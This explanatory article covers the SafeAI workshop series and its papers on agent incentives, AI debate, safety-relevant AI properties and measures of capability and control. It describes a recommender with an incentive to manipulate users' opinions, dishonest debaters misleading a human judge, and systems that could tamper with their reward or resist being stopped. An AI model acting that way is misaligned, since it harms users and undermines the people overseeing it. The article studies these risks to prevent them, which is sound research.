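A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has nodes for the decision, what the agent wants (the utility), and the other variables. Arrows show what affects what, and never form a loop. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

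In a paper for SafeAI 2020, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, used such diagrams to find out what a capable agent has reason to do, without looking inside it. They gave two tests for problems with a single decision:

- **Control:** an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if, and only if, a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.
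- **Response:** an agent can have an incentive to respond to a variable if, and only if, a path runs from it to something the agent observes, the decision can affect the utility, and the observation adds useful information to what the agent already knows.

Consider a system that chooses posts for a social media user and wants clicks. The main path in its diagram is:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown → new opinions → clicks

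Two more arrows run from original opinions to new opinions, and from posts shown to clicks.

| Variable | Incentive to control it? | Incentive to respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No, the posts come later | Yes, through the model |
| Model of opinions | No, the posts come later | Yes, the system observes it and it helps to predict clicks |
| New opinions | Yes, the posts change them and they affect clicks | No, they don't exist yet when the system decides |

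The incentive to control new opinions is the worrying one. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could gain clicks by making users emotional.

The formal definition isolates this effect. Suppose that an optimal policy shows provocative posts, and the user, now agitated, clicks on 60% of them. Suppose also that the user would click on only 40% of the same posts if neutral posts had shaped their opinions instead. The system then gets more clicks by changing the user's opinions. If this is true under every optimal policy, the system has a control incentive.

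Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changes in the user's opinions then don't affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to control them. This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training the model on users who saw one post each. It can also fail if another variable is a proxy for the user's opinions.

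The response test is useful for studying discrimination. If race affects which school a student attends, and a university's system predicts grades from the school, the system may have an incentive to respond to race even though race isn't one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive.

The team soon revised the framework. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, combined this paper with an earlier one and made three main changes:

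- "Control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive", now defined for a particular situation in which the agent decides. The test in the diagram stayed the same.
- The response test became simpler. The analyst deletes every arrow that brings the decision useless information, then checks whether a path still runs from the variable to the decision.
- A separate idea, value of control, covers variables that an agent would benefit from setting whether or not it can. The recommender would like to set the user's original opinions, for example, but has no way to do so.

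The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the analyst has to know the causes beforehand. They also don't rule out side effects, since a robot with no incentive to control a vase may still knock it over while crossing the room. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later introduction by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, presents the approach as a way to predict behaviour without fully understanding a system's internal workings. It adds that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

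### When does the truth win a debate?

Some answers are too complicated for a person to check. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing system. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studied mathematically when this leads to true answers.

In their simplest model, the world is a list of facts, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but can hear only a limited number. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, the judge reaches the right answer, because an honest debater can reveal all of those facts alone.

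One more fact can be enough to make this fail. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, each part is equally likely to work or not, and each debater has nine turns. If all ten parts do work, the honest debater can show that nine of them work while the opponent talks about something else, and the judge will still see only a 50% chance that all ten work.

On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides until the last argument, or a dishonest debater can waste time by raising unlikely problems that take a turn to answer. Debate works better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Both sides then present their strongest points, and the result is close to the truth if the evidence they had no time for is roughly balanced. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result depends heavily on who speaks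 last. If it does, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

The model leaves out much of what makes real debates difficult. Its debaters know everything and can't flatter or threaten the judge. They never lie about a fact, because the judge could catch them. They also can't make broad claims and defend them under questioning, an ability Kovařík and Carey consider critical to making debate work.

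Experiments on debate since then have had mixed results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an advantage for debaters who believe what they argue, which helps the judge only if those beliefs are true. Of the studies it cites, one by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, while one by Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that AI debate did help with judging controversial claims.

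## Did SafeAI join the two fields, and what did it leave behind?

The organisers wanted AI and safety engineering "viewed as a larger whole" and hoped to bridge short-term and long-term issues, according to the description that Bajaj, Kumar and colleagues printed with the reports of AAAI's 2023 workshops. A varied programme can still fall short of that demanding standard if engineers and alignment researchers only take turns presenting their own work.

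### Sorting the papers by title

The titles in the first and last volumes give a rough measure of the mix. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019), in *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, have 22 papers, including Eckersley's invited one. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023*, have 28. Neither volume sorts them by field, so the count below is a new one, which applies this rule to the title alone:

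- **Alignment:** the title refers to an AI system's goals, values or rewards, to side effects or other unwanted habits of an agent, or to people's ability to interrupt it.
- **Engineering:** the title names a safety-critical use, such as driving or medicine, or a task in building a system and showing that it is safe, such as monitoring, verification, assurance, standards or failure analysis.
- **Other:** everything else, with attacks and defences against them in a row of their own.

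A title that fits both alignment and engineering counts as alignment.

| Group | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 7 (32%) | 14 (50%) |
| Alignment | 5 (23%) | 2 (7%) |
| Other: attacks and defences | 4 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Other: the rest | 6 (27%) | 4 (14%) |
| Total | 22 | 28 |

Between 2019 and 2023, engineering papers grew from about a third of the total to half, while alignment papers fell from five to two. The alignment papers also covered fewer topics. In 2019 they dealt with value alignment, side effects, interruptible systems and addictive behaviour in learning agents. Both of the 2023 papers are about learning a reward function.

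The numbers are small, and some of the classifications are debatable. A 2023 paper on adversarial policies by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman is counted under attacks, but it and a paper on safe reinforcement learning could both be classed as alignment. Moving them would raise alignment's 2023 share to 14%, still below its 2019 share. The backdoor-detection paper by Chen and colleagues is also under attacks, though many engineers would consider it engineering. Counting all the attack papers as engineering would bring engineering's share to 50% of papers in 2019 and 79% in 2023.

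Alignment papers could also be less prominent than their number suggests. SafeLife, the study of AI debate and the paper on incentives were all listed as posters in SafeAI's 2020 timetable. Each got a two-minute pitch, while two papers on assurance had a 40-minute session with a debate. Engineers who wanted to question the alignment researchers had to do so at the posters during coffee or lunch.

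The debates did get some people to discuss papers from the other field. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute was the discussant for the assurance papers. Alec Banks, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was the discussant for a session that included a paper on the risks of general AI.

### The 2023 panels

The invited sessions at the last edition were split much more evenly between the two fields than the papers were. Pedroza and colleagues list one panel and one talk from each field.

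One panel discussed alignment and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Its speakers were Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley, and Song-Chun Zhu of Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Beijing institute BIGAI. The other panel presented Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry, with Fateh Kaakai of the electronics company Thales, Souhaiel Khalfaoui of the car-parts maker Valeo and Augustin Lemesle of CEA. In the talks, Martin Rothfelder of Siemens described a research project on driverless regional trains, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford spoke about the foundations of cooperative AI.

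Speakers from both panels also had papers at the 2023 workshop. Russell co-wrote one of the two on reward learning, Kaakai co-wrote one on monitoring AI models, and Khalfaoui co-wrote one on assessing trustworthiness with Pedroza, the lead organiser. But each panel drew all its speakers from one field, so the programme didn't require the two fields to respond to each other. A mixed panel could have discussed, for example, what evidence an inspector should accept for a system whose goals are uncertain.

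### Papers that tried to connect the fields

Some authors attempted the connection within a single paper. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a paper from the first edition, observed that researchers usually studied one risk in one kind of system, such as interruptibility in reinforcement learning. They instead listed properties of AI systems that affect safety, so that developers could see which design choices create or avoid a problem. They took the properties from alignment research, from safety engineering and from other fields, including cybernetics, the older study of control and feedback. A few of them, put as questions:

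| Property | Question for the developer | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the reward | Can the system change whatever generates its reward? | Alignment |
| Self-modification | Can it change its own goals or abilities while pursuing an overall goal? | Alignment |
| Role in preventing harm | If people rely on it for safety, is there a fail-safe and a backup? | Safety engineering |
| Outside resources | What happens if it loses power or its GPS signal? | Safety engineering |
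| Termination | Can a computation run forever and use up ever more resources? | Software verification |
| Operator intervention | Can someone stop it, and does it cooperate when stopping conflicts with its goal? | Both |

The two fields overlap most in the last row. Engineers have long fitted machines with emergency stops, and they check that using one leaves the machine in a safe state. Alignment researchers ask whether a system's goals give it a reason to prevent the stop. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put both concerns under one heading, and a developer of an autonomous machine would need to address both.

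The survey also applied an engineering concern, timing, to alignment experiments. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent and its surroundings take turns. A real robot's surroundings can change while the robot is choosing its next action, so results from turn-taking experiments may not apply to it.

Developers can use a list like this to decide what to ask, but not to judge how much each answer matters in their product. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues called the list a first step and did not claim it was complete. The same four researchers and Jess Whittlestone later matched AI techniques with safety issues in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), published at ECAI, a European AI conference.

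Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, tried to make arguments about powerful AI more precise through measurement. They thought that many discussions of superintelligence mix up how capable a system is, how general it is, and how much control it has. They proposed plotting an agent's success rate against the difficulty of its tasks, and defined the three quantities as follows:

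- **Capability** is the area under the curve.
- **Generality** is how steeply the curve falls once tasks become too hard.
- **Control** is H_max − H. Here H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the states the agent is expected to visit, and H_max is the highest value it could have. The result is an average over the tasks that the agent will probably complete.

Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty. One agent always succeeds on levels 1 to 5 and always fails above that, while another succeeds half the time on every level. Both have an area of 5, so they are equally capable. The first is more general under this definition of generality because it has no gaps among the easier tasks, so a user can rely on it for anything up to level 5.

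The area also has an advantage over a simple average, because adding many impossible tasks pushes the average towards zero but doesn't change the area. Burden and Hernández-Orallo took this approach from item response theory, which psychologists use to score people on questions of different difficulty.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo then applied the measures to an imaginary grid, where an agent has a limited number of steps to reach a goal and can fall into pits on the way. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal. The risk is the probability that the agent falls into a pit. They claimed that more control means less risk, because an agent that strays less from a successful path is less likely to fall into a pit.

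That argument has a gap, because control is an average over the grids where the agent usually succeeds, while risk is an average over all of them. An agent that walks straight to the goal on half the grids and straight into a pit on the other half has high control and a 50% risk. Another agent that wanders a little on every grid but always avoids the pits has less control and no risk. Burden and Hernández-Orallo added that deliberate behaviour makes a system safer only when its goals match people's safety standards. Alignment therefore remains a separate problem, even when control is measured well.

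Burden and Hernández-Orallo's paper took its list of dangers from alignment research, including misread goals and systems that resist correction. It treats risk in a way closer to engineering, giving the probability of a defined accident in a stated environment. They also suggested using the measures to mark out a safe area, a range of difficulty within which the agent behaves predictably, much like the defined operating environment in an assurance case. The work had backing from both fields, as Burden was then at York and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund it.

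In 2023 Pittaras and McGregor presented a scheme for classifying the causes of publicly known AI incidents. It brought an engineering practice to AI, since accident investigators in aviation and other industries have long worked back from a failure to its causes. The organisers placed the paper in a session with work on assurance and formal verification. Incident records could help both fields, because an investigator has to consider a badly chosen objective as well as a broken part.

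### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers' most ambitious attempt to join the fields was a shared map of the subject. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides, explains the plan. People from both fields would agree on terms and categories, describe the needs, practices and gaps in each category, and perhaps turn the result into a formal body of knowledge. The organisers wanted to coordinate with similar efforts by the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind and York's Assuring Autonomy programme.

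They held a first meeting at AISafety in August 2019 and a second at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI met in New York. Participants at the second meeting wanted an interactive online knowledge base that researchers, engineers and regulators could each enter from their own starting point. They had not decided what form it would take, or even whether it should be a wiki.

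They also discussed whether AGI belonged on the map. They saw a reason to include it in the fact that some of its problems, such as value alignment and explainability, already have counterparts in present-day systems. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would appear only in more powerful systems, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term. The draft categories also left out policy and governance, and the group was unsure whether ethics should have its own category.

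At the end of the meeting, people from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers planned to release a specification of the map's form, categories and governance within a couple of months, and to hold another workshop at IJCAI 2020.

The initiative does not seem to have produced a finished map. It did produce the slides and a session at SafeAI 2020 with two papers, one by Burden and Hernández-Orallo and one on AI forensics. Hernández-Orallo also took the idea to a conference on dependable computer systems in a two-page text, *AI Safety Landscape* (2020). Agreeing on a common vocabulary was probably harder than running a workshop, where participants could publish papers without agreeing with each other.

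### The influence of the papers and of the venue

The SafeAI papers with the clearest later influence were more specialised than these attempts to connect the two fields. Researchers were still citing the backdoor-detection paper in 2026, and the assurance templates were a step towards York's AMLAS guidance. Each mainly influenced work within one field.

The closest thing to an exchange between the two fields concerns confidence. Later SafeLife work has a fallback similar to the one Henne and colleagues studied for cars, but this does not show that one group took the idea from the other.

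It is also difficult to credit the workshop with its papers' achievements. Chen and colleagues' paper dates from 2018, before the first workshop, and the papers on SafeLife and AI debate date from 2019, before their presentation in February 2020. Readers could have found such papers without SafeAI, so citations of them mainly reflect the work itself.

A collaboration that began at the workshop would be better evidence of the workshop's own influence. Hernández-Orallo, who works on measurement, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on existential risk, wrote several papers together, but the workshop probably did not introduce them. Their 2019 survey already lists both as affiliated with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

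### After the last edition

Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues name the workshops at AAAI's 2024 conference, and SafeAI is not among them. The organisers did not announce an end to the series, or give a reason for one, in their summary of the 2023 workshop. SafeAI received far more submissions in 2023 than in its first year, so a lack of interest from authors is not an obvious explanation.

*Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, does not list SafeAI either, but several of the 49 workshops that year covered parts of its subject. One dealt with governance, alignment, morality and law, another with preparing for a world with superintelligence, and a third with datasets and evaluators for AI safety. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, reported that its president, Peter Mattson, spoke at the third about the role of standard safety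 benchmarks. In January 2026, AAAI's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?* covered alignment, robustness and verifiability, but only for agents built on large language models.

AAAI's main conference also had a track on safe, robust and responsible AI in 2024 and one on alignment in 2025, and its calls for 2026 again included a special track on alignment. These tracks gave alignment researchers a more prestigious place to publish than a workshop volume. Nothing on record connects the new tracks with the end of the workshop.

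AISafety, the sister workshop at IJCAI, outlasted SafeAI. It began in Macau in August 2019, with sessions on autonomous vehicles and on value alignment, among others (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). Six months after the last SafeAI, it merged for one edition with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. All eight of SafeAI's 2023 organisers were among the 14 editors of the joint volume, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*.

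The 2024 edition in Jeju, South Korea, was much smaller. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions and eight accepted papers. By the sorting rule above, none of the eight is about alignment. The organisers had added a question on how to safeguard generative AI, and two papers were about detecting unusual or machine-written text. The keynotes covered certifying AI in aviation and the findings of Confiance.ai.

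AISafety does not appear on IJCAI's list of workshops for 2025, although that list skips several workshop numbers and may be incomplete. It is also missing from the 2026 list, which has separate workshops on four narrower subjects: safe AI agents, robust generative AI, the safety of AI-generated content, and safe physical AI.

A newer workshop at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) also uses the name SafeAI. It first met in 2025, and its second edition met in Amsterdam in August 2026. It has different organisers from the AAAI series and publishes no proceedings.

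The newer workshop covers some of the same topics. SafeAI's 2025 schedule includes a talk by Paul Miller on applying an assurance method, listed as ASLAM (probably a misspelling of AMLAS), to unmanned ground vehicles. The call for SafeAI (2026) focuses on AI agents and lists reward hacking under engineering and deployment. The first speaker announced for 2026 was Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper on incentives for the AAAI workshop in 2020.
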